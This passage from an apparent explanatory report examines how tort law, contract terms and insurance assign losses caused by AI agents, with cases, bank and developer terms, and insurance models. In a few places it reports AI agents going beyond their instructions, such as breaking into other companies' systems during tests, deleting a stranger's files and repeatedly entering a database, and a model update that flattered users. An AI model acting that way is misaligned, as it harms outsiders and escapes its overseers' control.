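- Once a developer has published an open model, it no longer controls the copies, so it is hard to say that they act on its behalf.
- A model can behave sensibly and still do harm because its developer was careless, for example by connecting it to an unreliable database.
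- Courts would need a standard for careless software. They could compare a diagnostic model's error rate with that of doctors, but once most doctors use the model, they would be comparing it with itself.

These are good reasons not to treat developers as employers, but they are less convincing for deployers, which choose the agent's task and benefit from its work much as an employer does. The standard of care is also easier to identify for routine work that clerks still do. In 2019, the EU's expert group recommended employer-like liability for deployers.

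### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts impose strict liability for some activities, which *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes as unusual and as creating a high risk of harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Blasting with dynamite is the standard example, because debris may land somewhere unexpected even if the crew plans the explosion well.

Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI qualifies for strict liability because models are getting better at breaking into computer systems and their makers accept that no safeguard can remove all the risk. Strict liability might make the company hosting a model and the company using it jointly liable for harm from testing or use. Juries would not have to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. Porcaro, who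 teaches law at Duke University, wrote the paper soon after OpenAI disclosed that a model under test had broken into other companies' systems.

He concedes a serious difficulty. Courts have traditionally identified these activities by their risk of physical harm, but a break-in usually causes financial loss or exposes data. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where an attack on a computer system also causes physical damage. State legislatures could also adopt the rule by statute.

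Ramakrishnan adds two legal objections. Under the American Law Institute's current summary of the law, an activity in common use cannot be abnormally dangerous, and he expects dangerous capabilities to spread quickly to other developers. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. The second objection does not apply to Porcaro's example, because a developer that tests its own model is using it.

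Ramakrishnan's broader objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, although the developer receives only part of the benefit. If it had to pay whenever someone used information about medicine doses for self-harm, it might train the model to refuse many useful questions. Some defenders of strict liability answer that governments should subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would leave the developer with the same reason to block answers about doses. His reply is strong for models that give information but weaker for an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer, since society loses little if developers block that behaviour.

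In an abstract that Robinette posted online, the American tort scholar Mark Geistfeld argues that strict liability for AI companies could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. People already insure themselves against many losses, so companies would be buying cover for the same losses, and this extra cost could exceed the value of the added safety.

### Who has answered for an AI's output

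Few cases have been decided, but several courts have rejected the argument that a company is not responsible for what its AI tells people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline refused to pay it. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected that argument. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded the passenger about C$800 in damages, interest and fees.

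Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, suggests that the case could establish a duty of care for companies that use chatbots. The precedent is limited because the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. The passenger was also a customer relying on information from the company he was paying, a relationship that is one of the exceptions to the rule against compensating purely financial loss. A stranger whose files an agent deletes has no such relationship with the deployer.

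In Germany, the Munich I Regional Court ruled against Google on 28 May 2026 over AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results. The summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams, apparently because the system confused them with other companies, according to So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and rejected the company's argument that users could check the facts themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). It also held that free speech protection does not cover such statements, according to the trade magazine Security Management.

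The court granted an interim injunction against repeating the claims, so it did not decide whether Google owed compensation (Vetrugno 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). German courts can issue such orders without proof of fault, but damages normally require it. Google said it would appeal.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, rejected him because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let most of the discrimination case proceed, on the theory that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because the employers had delegated hiring decisions to it.

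In May 2025 the judge preliminarily allowed Mobley to pursue the age claim as a collective action, which applicants aged 40 and over across the country could opt into. AI Standard of Care's *Agentic AI Liability* mistakenly calls it a class action. The judge had not decided whether the software discriminated.

The "agent" in that case is Workday itself, a company that can break the law, so the ruling avoids the problem that software cannot. The ruling also depends on statutes that make employers' agents liable, which rejected job applicants can use but claimants in ordinary negligence cases cannot.

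### The file-deletion case

| Claim | Best argument | Where it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the deployer | It gave the agent permission to delete other people's files | It may have reasonably relied on the software firm's assurances |
| Negligence by the software firm | A recoverable folder would have saved the files | The deployer may have turned that feature off |
| Negligence by the developer | Agents were known to go beyond their instructions | Proof that better training would have prevented this deletion |
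| Vicarious liability of the deployer | It would have to pay if a clerk had done the same | The agent committed no legal wrong |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | No precaution removes the risk completely | Tidying files is ordinary work with no physical danger |

In the earlier example, the victim could show only a one-in-three chance that the missing safeguard caused her loss, which is too low. She may do better by basing her claim on a different missing precaution. If the agent had lacked permission to delete her files, it could not have deleted them in any run. If deleted files had gone to a recoverable folder, she could have restored them however often the agent made a mistake, provided somebody noticed in time. The failure to take either precaution would probably pass the but-for test.

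If she could rely only on the confirmation step, medical malpractice law might help. Herbosch thinks AI raises causation problems similar to those courts already handle in malpractice cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. Some American courts award a patient part of the damages when a doctor's carelessness reduced the patient's chance of recovery. A similar approach would give the individual about €1,700 of her €5,000. However, courts have mostly confined that rule to medicine.

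The company's larger problem is the kind of loss it suffered. A common-law court would probably reject its claims for restoration costs and lost sales as pure economic loss, as in an American product liability case, unless the deleted files counted as its property. The company might do better in France, where the law has no general rule against compensating such loss. Even a court that ruled for the company might reduce the award if the company had kept important records in a shared store without a backup.

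Ramakrishnan discusses a similar case, in which an agent repeatedly gets into a stranger's database. It damages nothing, but the owner spends heavily on investigating the intrusions and improving security. He says American tort law offers the owner nothing, and suggests that courts could base a new duty on computer-crime law. That duty might not help our two victims, because the agent in their case had permission to use the file store.

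The fixes to vicarious liability would not solve the company's problem either. They would let it recover only what it could have recovered if a clerk had deleted the files, and the rule on pure economic loss also applies to losses caused by clerks.

The individual's simplest claim is against the deployer, because the agent's permission settings would show what the deployer had allowed it to do. She would not need an expert to run the agent thousands of times, but she would still have to obtain those settings and pay for the lawsuit.

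## Contract as a substitute

If the individual wins her claim, the deployer will try to pass the cost back to the software firm or the developer. Whether it succeeds depends mostly on the contracts it accepted when it bought the agent. Contracts also determine who pays when an agent harms its own user, for instance by transferring her money to the wrong account.

### What developers promise their customers

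OpenAI's agreement with business customers, in the version dated 1 May 2025, contains most of the clauses that matter here.

| Clause | What the parties agree |
|---|---|
| Warranties (12.1) | The service will work in all material respects as its documentation describes |
| Disclaimer (12.2) | Otherwise the service comes "as is", with no promise of accurate output or corrected defects |
| End users and output (3.2, 4.3) | The customer answers for all activity under its account and for checking the output |
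| Indemnification by OpenAI (13.1) | OpenAI covers claims that its services infringe intellectual property |
| Indemnification by the customer (13.2) | The customer covers claims related to its own applications, its content or its breaches of the agreement |
| Indirect liability (14.1) | Neither side pays for lost profits or other indirect loss, except in cases such as gross negligence |
| Amount of liability (14.2) | Neither side owes more than the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and unpaid fees |
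| Arbitration (15.1) | A private arbitrator, not a court, decides disputes |

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, here the damages and lawyers' fees from an outsider's lawsuit. OpenAI indemnifies customers against copyright claims over its service. Customers must indemnify OpenAI against any claim related to an application they build, such as a file-tidying agent running on OpenAI's model. Because the cap does not apply to indemnities, a software firm could owe OpenAI far more than it paid in fees. The customer's indemnity has no exception for harm that OpenAI's negligence helped cause, although many American courts require very clear wording before they make one company pay for another's negligence.

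The warranty gives customers little help with agent errors. If the documentation warns that agents make mistakes, an agent that makes one still works as described.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make the user responsible for what an agent does on her behalf, including its purchases (section 14). She must also supervise the agent in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. Section 7 makes her "solely responsible" for actions she takes through connected apps.

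A duty to supervise is reasonable for a single large payment but harder to justify for routine work, because an agent saves its user little time if she has to review every step. Section 14 does not expressly release OpenAI from liability for a badly designed agent, but any limits in the user's main contract would still apply to her claim.

Other developers' terms also limit their legal exposure. xAI's business terms create no direct contract with its customers' end users and make each customer responsible to xAI for its own end users. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, European business customers contract with an Irish subsidiary, so they would bring a contract claim against that company, not its American parent. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service* caps the company's total liability to shops that supply it with product listings at $1,000.

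Anthropic's consumer terms, which also cover its coding agent Claude Code on personal plans, forbid using its services to gain unauthorised access to any system. If the agent broke into a system without being told to, a freelancer on such a plan would have to argue that she had not "used" it to do so.

### Where the loss ends up

Suppose the software firm copies OpenAI's business terms into its own contract with the deployer, which pays €6,000 a year for the agent. A court orders the deployer to pay the individual €5,000 and the company €200,000 for restoring its records. The deployer can recover at most €6,000 from the software firm, and only if it proves a breach of contract. It must cover the remaining €199,000 or more itself, unless its insurance covers the loss.

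If the victims sue the developer instead and win, the developer can demand the whole €205,000 from the software firm under the indemnity. The software firm can then demand it from the deployer. Whichever company the victims sue, the deployer bears the loss if it can pay.

If the deployer is insolvent, the loss passes back to the software firm and then to the developer, because none of these clauses reduces what a developer owes people outside the contract. An indemnity from a start-up with €50,000 in the bank would give the developer little protection. Victims with no good claim against the software firm or the developer bear the loss themselves.

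### When an agent's purchase binds its user

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that 49 U.S. states have adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no human reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 similarly allows this if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Neither statute specifies when an AI agent's mistake is attributable to its user.

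An order within the user's instructions clearly binds her. If an order goes beyond them, courts would probably borrow from the law on human agents, which lets a seller rely on the authority a customer appeared to give. A user who lets an AI agent shop through her own account gives the seller no reason to doubt the order, so the shop that sold the journalist $31 worth of eggs could probably have kept the money. Its claim would have been weaker if it should have noticed a mistake, such as an order for 4,000 eggs for one household.

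The Uniform Act also lets an individual cancel a transaction if she made an error while dealing with another party's software and the software gave her no chance to correct it. Because that rule covers errors "made by the individual", it's doubtful whether it extends to errors by her own agent. EU consumers have a simpler remedy, since they can return most goods bought online within 14 days for any reason.

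Businesses face the same problem with the agents that serve their customers. A company that lets its customer-service agent grant refunds would probably have to honour a refund the agent offered by mistake, because the customer cannot see the limits on the agent's authority. The Hangzhou court refused to enforce a chatbot's promise partly because the developer had never authorised the chatbot to make it.

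Payment companies have been building systems to record what the user authorised. In 2025, Mastercard and Visa both announced schemes in which an agent pays with a token, a substitute for the card number that can carry limits set by the cardholder. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, the user signs a digital "mandate" that states what the agent may buy. Meta and Sierra, a customer-service company, are developing a standard called Poppy for agents to identify themselves and get the customer's permission (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*).

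A signed spending limit would settle most disputes over whether an agent spent too much, but it would not settle who pays when the agent stays within the limit and buys the wrong thing. Mike Lozanoff, who runs JPMorgan Chase's services for merchants, said it was unclear who would be responsible for fixing such an error, according to TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*.

### JPMorgan and the other banks

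In October 2026, JPMorgan warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the losses. This matches JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, under which a customer is responsible if her AI agent misinterprets her instructions, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it".

Two other clauses limit this. The terms do not reduce the bank's obligations to clients under applicable law, and any other agreement between the customer and the bank takes precedence over them. The main such agreement for current accounts is JPMorgan Chase's *Deposit Account Agreement and Privacy Notice* (2026).

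The applicable law includes the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, often to $50 if she reports the problem quickly. A contract cannot waive that protection. But under the official commentary on the rules, a customer who gives her access details to someone, such as a family member or co-worker, is fully liable if that person exceeds her instructions, until she tells the bank to stop honouring that person's transfers. If courts apply this to AI agents, JPMorgan's notice adds little to what the customer would owe anyway.

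A customer would have a better claim if a criminal hijacked her agent, because she never gave the criminal permission. Business customers cannot bring claims under the act, although JPMorgan's deposit agreement has identical terms for personal and business accounts.

JPMorgan also requires agents to say truthfully that they are AI whenever anyone asks. *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*, a post by the security company PromptArmor, objects that no language model can do this every time. One wrong answer from her agent could therefore put even a careful customer in breach of the terms.

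Other banks have chosen different mixtures of bans and disclaimers:

- **Wells Fargo** tightened its terms from 24 November 2026. A customer who gives an agent her login details is liable for its errors unless a consumer protection statute applies, and the bank has no duty to check whether the agent is acting within its instructions, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). The bank's own summary, Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, is softer: requests through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you".
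- **Citi** does not let outside agents log in or make transactions, as Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports. It has also revised its terms to treat transactions by an agent as approved by the customer.
- **Bank of America** is limiting agents' access until it has protocols that establish who is liable for payments they authorise. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

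The bans have not kept agents out. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, large banks have detected agents inside accounts after customers handed over their passwords, often against the bank's terms. The Korea Daily reports that Bill Demchak, PNC Bank's chief executive, argues that developers should be responsible for accidents the agents cause. He has an interest in saying so, but he is right that neither the bank nor the customer can fix the model that makes the mistakes.

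### The case for contract

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach an efficient arrangement regardless of who the law initially makes responsible for the loss. Unlike a statute, which sets one rule for everybody, a contract can be tailored to the customer.

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of destroying records worth €1 million to the business that uses it. A developer that had to cover this loss would need to charge about €100 more a year. A florist with a good backup would rather keep the €100, and a hospital might gladly pay it. A law requiring every developer to cover the loss would make the florist pay for cover it doesn't need.

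There is evidence that large customers can get terms they want. In 2023, when businesses worried about copyright claims over their use of generative AI, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised within about three months to protect paying customers against them. OpenAI puts no cap on that protection and cannot materially reduce it without the customer's written agreement. Developers may be more willing to cover copyright because they chose the training data, whereas damage by an agent depends partly on the access a customer gives it. But a model's tendency to go beyond its instructions is also the developer's doing, and customers would have to negotiate cover for that.

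Contracts also let companies try out different precautions. Hong reports that the German bank Scalable Capital opened its investment platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August 2026. Customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money. This is probably better than JPMorgan's ban or Wells Fargo's disclaimer, and it did not require legislation.

The argument holds only if the parties bear the loss themselves. If the records in the example belong to people outside the contract, the florist still saves €100 by declining the cover, but those people bear the expected loss of €100. The developer and deployer can then agree on a price that leaves out part of the cost of using the agent.

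### Terms that nobody negotiated

Using contract as a substitute for liability law also depends on real bargaining, which rarely happens when a consumer or a small shop clicks "I agree". In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), a new car's steering apparently failed and the buyer's wife was hurt. The manufacturer relied on a standard warranty that promised only to replace defective parts. New Jersey's highest court refused to enforce that limit, partly because the large American carmakers all used the same form and a buyer could not get better terms elsewhere. The court also let the wife sue, though she had not bought the car.

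If every major developer disclaimed responsibility for its agents' actions, a user could argue that the terms were unconscionable. American courts usually require both an unfair bargaining process and an unfair result to find a term unconscionable. The AI LEAD Act would ban some of these disclaimers outright.

Arbitration clauses are harder to defeat because a federal statute protects them. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), customers complained about a $30.22 charge on a phone advertised as free. The Supreme Court enforced a clause that required each of them to arbitrate individually, overriding California's rule against such clauses. Few people will arbitrate alone when an AI agent makes a wrong purchase of that size.

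Consumers in the EU are better protected. Under a 1993 directive, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. She could therefore challenge a clause making her "solely responsible" for errors she could not have prevented. The directive normally does not protect small businesses, even if they had as little chance to negotiate.

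### What contract does for the two victims

The company and the individual never agreed to any terms, so no liability cap or arbitration clause limits their claims. But the doctrine of privity generally stops them from enforcing a promise the software firm made to the deployer, such as a promise that the agent would ask before deleting anything. English and American law make an exception where the contracting parties meant the promise to benefit an outsider, but commercial contracts often expressly exclude such rights.

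If a separate company hosts the file store, the victims may have a contract with that company. The contract would help them only if the host had promised backups or protection from other users. Otherwise the host merely carried out a deletion requested by an account that had permission to delete.

The host could nonetheless use its terms to protect its customers from one another. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), one yacht broke a sailing rule before a race and sank another. The House of Lords held that the owners had made a contract with each other by entering the race under the club's rules. The owner at fault had to pay for all the damage, as those rules required, rather than the much lower maximum set by statute.

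A file store's operator could likewise require every business that connects an agent to pay other customers for what the agent destroys. If the rule covered lost sales, the company could claim its €3 million without showing that its files were property or that anyone had been careless. But the operator would need to adopt the rule before the accident, and businesses that wanted to use agents might choose a store without such a rule.

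## Insurance as a substitute

Under typical contract terms, the deployer in the file-deletion case must pay the €205,000 court award itself unless it has liability insurance. The insurance will not cover the company's €3 million in lost sales if no court will make the deployer pay for them.

The company could insure itself instead. Some cyber policies cover a business's own lost data and income without requiring proof that anyone was at fault. Such a policy may be its best chance of recovering the €3 million, although the insurer could argue that a deletion by an agent with permission to use the file store was not a cyber incident.

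### How insurers price a risk

To set a premium, an insurer multiplies the chance of a claim by its likely size to get the expected loss, then adds its costs, a profit and a charge for holding enough money to survive a bad year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to AI agents. Its formula also accounts for how heavily a business uses its agents, what safeguards it has and how likely many customers are to suffer losses together. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells insurance for agents, so the paper's optimistic claims about this market deserve some scepticism.

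**Loss data.** Insurers usually use past claims to estimate how likely and how large future ones will be. They have few claims involving AI agents, many disputes end in confidential settlements, and old claims soon become a poor guide to new ones. Trout and colleagues note that the length of task an agent can complete alone doubles about every four months. By the end of a one-year policy, a customer could be using agents that handle tasks eight times as long as those agents could handle when the insurer set the price.

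The same researchers compared public counts of AI incidents with measures of AI use from 2023 to 2025. Incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent, but the worst incidents became more serious. The researchers rightly consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions, since some counts depend on what journalists happened to report.

A risk can be insurable even when data is missing. Early American nuclear insurers estimated one serious accident in about 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly correct. A government report of the time estimated one in 20,000 years. Insurers can also test AI agents directly. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from agents' recorded behaviour and the setting in which a business uses them.

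Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of owing €205,000. The expected loss is €205 per business, and the insurer can expect about ten claims a year. If the claims are independent, it will receive more than 20 in only about one year in 600, so it needs a fairly small reserve.

Now suppose all 10,000 use the same model, and claims arise only when a faulty update hits them all at once, on average once in 1,000 years. Each business's expected loss is still €205, but the insurer would owe €2.05 billion in the year of the update. If investors want 5 per cent a year for keeping that sum available, each business would have to pay about €10,250 a year, 50 times its expected loss. Real risks lie between these extremes, and insurers can pass part of them to reinsurers, companies that insure insurers.

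AI agents are more likely than most things insurers cover to cause many similar claims at once, because three developers supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of business deployments. In 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model flatter users, and the company withdrew it a week later. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could let through thousands of defective units and lead to thousands of identical claims. Software firms often keep a second developer's model ready as a backup, but that helps more with outages than with errors nobody has noticed.

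Insurers mostly deal with failures that affect many policyholders at once by keeping coverage limits low and excluding losses caused by the underlying model. The exclusion removes much of the protection buyers want. It is also hard to apply without detailed logs, since the insurer must show that the model caused the loss, not the software firm's settings.

Liability insurers need settled law because a single ruling can change what thousands of policyholders owe. According to Trout and colleagues, unexpected shifts in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. If an appeal court treated chatbots as products, as the trial judge did in *Garcia*, the ruling could have a similar effect on policies insurers have already sold.

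The stalled bills matter to insurers too. A strict liability statute would probably bring more claims, but insurers would no longer have to guess which precautions a jury will consider reasonable.

Policy wording adds another uncertainty because many policies limit what the insurer pays for each event. After the attacks on the Twin Towers, billions of dollars depended on whether there had been one event or two. If a bad dataset makes an AI agent give the same wrong advice to 5,000 people, insurers and customers could similarly dispute whether that is one event or 5,000.

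### Silent cover and the new exclusions

Insurers wrote most of their standard policies before anyone used AI agents, so those policies neither expressly cover nor exclude agents. Lawyers call this protection "silent" cover. Levine, Pappas and Zullo (2025) argue that, unless it excludes AI, an ordinary general liability policy should pay when AI causes bodily injury or property damage, because AI is just another cause of harm. According to Trout and colleagues, more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to agents was silent as of March 2026.

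Under silent cover, the insurer has not charged for the risk, and the customer may find out only after an accident whether it was insured. Lyons compares this with "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when insurers found that ordinary policies were paying for losses from hacking. They added exclusions and then sold separate cyber policies.

Verisk, an American insurance data firm, owns the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use. In January 2026 it made three optional AI exclusions available, as Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes:

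| Form | What it excludes if it arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, such as defamation |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage, under the part of the policy for products and completed work |

Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the exclusion forms' definition of generative AI, which includes any trained system able to create "content or responses", including code. The definition covers agents built on language models, even when the harm comes from an agent's action rather than its writing.

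The phrase "arising out of" is likely to cause more trouble. Suppose a furniture maker asks a chatbot how much weight a shelf can hold, an engineer approves the answer, and the shelf collapses on a customer. The insurer would say the injury arose out of generative AI, while the furniture maker would say it arose out of the defective shelf. American courts often read the phrase broadly, but they also tend to interpret unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour.

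Some insurers have drafted their own exclusions. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, which cites the Financial Times. WR Berkley's proposal would reportedly exclude any claim resulting from any use of AI. Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have also filed exclusion forms. Trout and colleagues report that regulators have approved more than 80 per cent of such filings.

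Insurers can choose whether to use an approved form, so these numbers do not show how many businesses have lost cover. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends clients in insurance disputes, told Jergler that the rise in filings was probably a prelude to insurers using the forms. In September 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI and that the market was split.

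The new general liability exclusions would make little difference in the file-deletion case, because the standard American form has excluded electronic data from its definition of tangible property for more than twenty years. The deployer would have to rely on its cyber or professional liability policy. The exclusions matter more to people physically injured by AI, because general liability policies are meant to cover such claims.

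### Cover written for AI

A few companies now sell insurance that expressly covers AI failures. Some add a clause to an existing cyber policy, often with a lower limit for AI losses. Others sell separate policies for harms such as false statements by a chatbot, data leaks and copyright infringement.

The German reinsurer Munich Re sells an older product, aiSure, that backs a vendor's performance guarantee. The policy pays if the system's measured performance falls below the guarantee. This suits a buyer who worries that a model will get worse over time. It would not help after a single disaster if the agent's overall error rate stayed within the guarantee. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong files once in 5,000 runs could still meet its guarantee.

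Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026, according to the website Insure Your Agent. The same site reports that Armilla, which sells policies on behalf of the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer, raised its limit to $25 million per organisation in January 2026.

AIUC links its insurance to an audit standard called AIUC-1. Rune Kvist, a former Anthropic employee, leads the company, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann is an investor, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Established insurers back the policies, which cover losses of up to $50 million. AIUC sells them to firms that make AI agents, so they can protect their business customers.

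In February 2026, AIUC issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses caused by an agent's false statements, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). That would cover a case like the Air Canada chatbot's invented discount. It is less clear whether the policy would cover an agent that has the facts right but deletes the wrong folder.

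Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that, to get the AIUC-1 certificate, a firm must satisfy an outside auditor on more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, safety and reliability. The agent must also reach set scores in technical tests, which the firm has to repeat every quarter. The standard requires specific safeguards against false statements, such as filters that check answers against source documents. These requirements are much more demanding than an annual questionnaire.

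The AIUC-1 standard does not cover the developer of the underlying model, so a firm can pass even if the model it uses has a hidden defect. AIUC also writes the standard and earns money when customers pass. This conflict of interest would matter less if AIUC bore a large share of the losses, because a lenient audit would then cost it money.

Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, goes further than periodic testing. It monitors a client's agents, blocks harmful actions and insures the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). An insurer in that position could have stopped the deletion in our case, which would have helped the victims more than a payment afterwards.

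There is no reliable figure for the size of the AI insurance market. American regulators collect separate figures on cyber insurance, and Trout and colleagues want them to do the same for AI. They describe current AI cover as expensive and scarce, with limits between a tenth and a hundredth of what the largest businesses will need. For comparison, cyber insurance, which has existed for more than two decades, brings in about $16 billion in premiums worldwide.

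### Do insurers make their customers safer?

A business has less reason to prevent accidents if its insurer will pay for them, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers can counter this with deductibles, lower premiums for safer customers, inspections, safety conditions, and refusal to insure or to pay (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Insurance reduces harm only if these measures outweigh the moral hazard. A legal duty to insure, like the one in the European Parliament's 2020 draft, would strengthen these measures, because a business that no insurer accepted would have to stop operating.

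The threat of higher premiums works only if insurers can tell safe systems from dangerous ones, and there is some evidence that they could. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted books from different developers' models, the results varied greatly even though the models were about equally capable. Trout and colleagues think the difference came from the developers' safeguards.

Anaesthesia is one of the best examples of insurance improving safety. After American malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the anaesthetists' professional society began pooling confidential claims to study what had gone wrong. Doctors who adopted the resulting safety practices paid 15 to 25 per cent less in premiums. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s.

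Insurers were not the only cause, since monitoring equipment also improved and doctors had their own reasons to want fewer deaths. Still, the case shows how insurers can reduce harm by sharing their data, learning which precautions prevent claims, and paying doctors to take them. Property insurers did something similar in 1894 when they helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical equipment for fire hazards.

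Cyber insurance is a closer match for AI, and its record is much weaker. Insurers kept their claims data private until several formed a pool in 2021. They competed for customers by accepting lax security and were slow to require basic measures such as a second login step. Ransomware attacks then surged, and premiums jumped in 2020 and 2021. Insurers also pass about half of cyber premiums and much of the risk to reinsurers, so they have less reason to inspect their customers.

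Many cyber insurers have relied on yearly questionnaires, which customers often answer wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. Some have also helped customers hide what went wrong. After a breach, lawyers may manage the investigation so that its findings stay out of court. This can reduce what the insurer pays, but other businesses learn nothing from the incident, and a victim loses the evidence she needs to prove carelessness. An AI insurer would have the same reason to keep an agent's logs private.

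Cyber insurers have improved. They now agree on some minimum security measures and can scan a customer's systems from outside in minutes. But much of this happened only because of a costly wave of attacks.

Trout draws on research from both sides and finds that insurers add little where customers already punish unsafe products. They add most where an accident would be catastrophic for outsiders, because companies there are more likely to underestimate the danger or be unable to pay for the damage. But insurers usually exclude catastrophes, so the market on its own would regulate customer-service agents, whose makers already have good reasons to fix them, and leave out the most dangerous models. He thinks only a carefully designed legal duty to insure would change this.

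### The nuclear model

American nuclear power is the usual precedent for such a duty. Private insurers would not cover the worst possible reactor accident, and electricity companies would not build reactors without cover. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which now works in layers:

1. Each reactor operator must buy private insurance, currently about $500 million of it.
2. If an accident costs more, all the country's operators contribute to a common fund of about $13 billion.
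3. Above that, the act caps the operators' liability, and Congress has undertaken to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

The government has set aside no money for the last layer of coverage for commercial reactors, though people often describe that layer as government insurance. In the act's early decades, the government did promise a fixed sum and charged operators a fee for it.

The common fund makes every operator responsible for the others' mistakes. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the operators created an institute to inspect one another's plants and a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, to cover damage to the plants themselves. Plants with good inspection results paid lower premiums. Serious incidents have since become much rarer. Federal regulators also licensed and inspected every plant throughout this period, so it is hard to say how much insurance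 contributed to the improvement.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, presented the nuclear system as a precedent for AI. His 2025 article proposes a narrow duty for a few leading developers to insure against catastrophic harm only. One specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover them all. A developer could not meet the duty through an insurer that it alone owns, since that would not transfer any risk.

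Trout and colleagues sketch a similar arrangement in which the government pays for losses beyond what the industry can bear. They expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI disasters costing up to about $50 billion and almost none above that. They also suggest strict liability for certain catastrophes, possibly with the developer as the only party victims can sue.

They argue for arranging state support in advance because of what happened after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which stopped major building projects and grounded airlines until the government intervened. If insurers suddenly withdrew AI cover after a disaster, the damage could be similar. But they acknowledge evidence that the government's terrorism programme, which amounts to a subsidy, has made policyholders less careful. A state guarantee for AI would need a fee that rises with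 the danger of the developer's models, and nobody yet knows how to set one.

Another objection is that people may not agree on what counts as an accident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which events qualify as an "AI incident", and even the nuclear system has this problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act, victims are excused from proving carelessness only if the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and it decided that Three Mile Island was not one. In that case it was at least clear which reactor had failed. If criminals used several companies' models to plan an attack, it could be impossible to tell whose model contributed, or whether the attack would have happened without any of them.

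A pool of AI developers would also have few members. About 95 reactors share the $13 billion fund, or roughly $140 million each. Five AI developers sharing a fund that size would owe $2.6 billion each. The largest could probably pay, but a smaller one might go bankrupt because of a rival's accident. A developer in another country that releases its model for free might pay nothing into the pool and still cause the disaster.

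AI developers also compete much more than electricity companies did when they set up their inspections. Most of those companies were local monopolies, so they lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they ran a reactor. Under a similar scheme, an AI developer would have to let its rivals, or an insurer they partly own, examine its unreleased models and near misses. Trout's single insurer could keep this information confidential, but the developers that own it would have to trust it with their most valuable secrets.

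## The agent break-ins of 2026 and the bills that followed

In the best-known incidents of 2026, a developer's own agents got into someone else's computers, usually during tests, so there was no doubt about whose model was involved.

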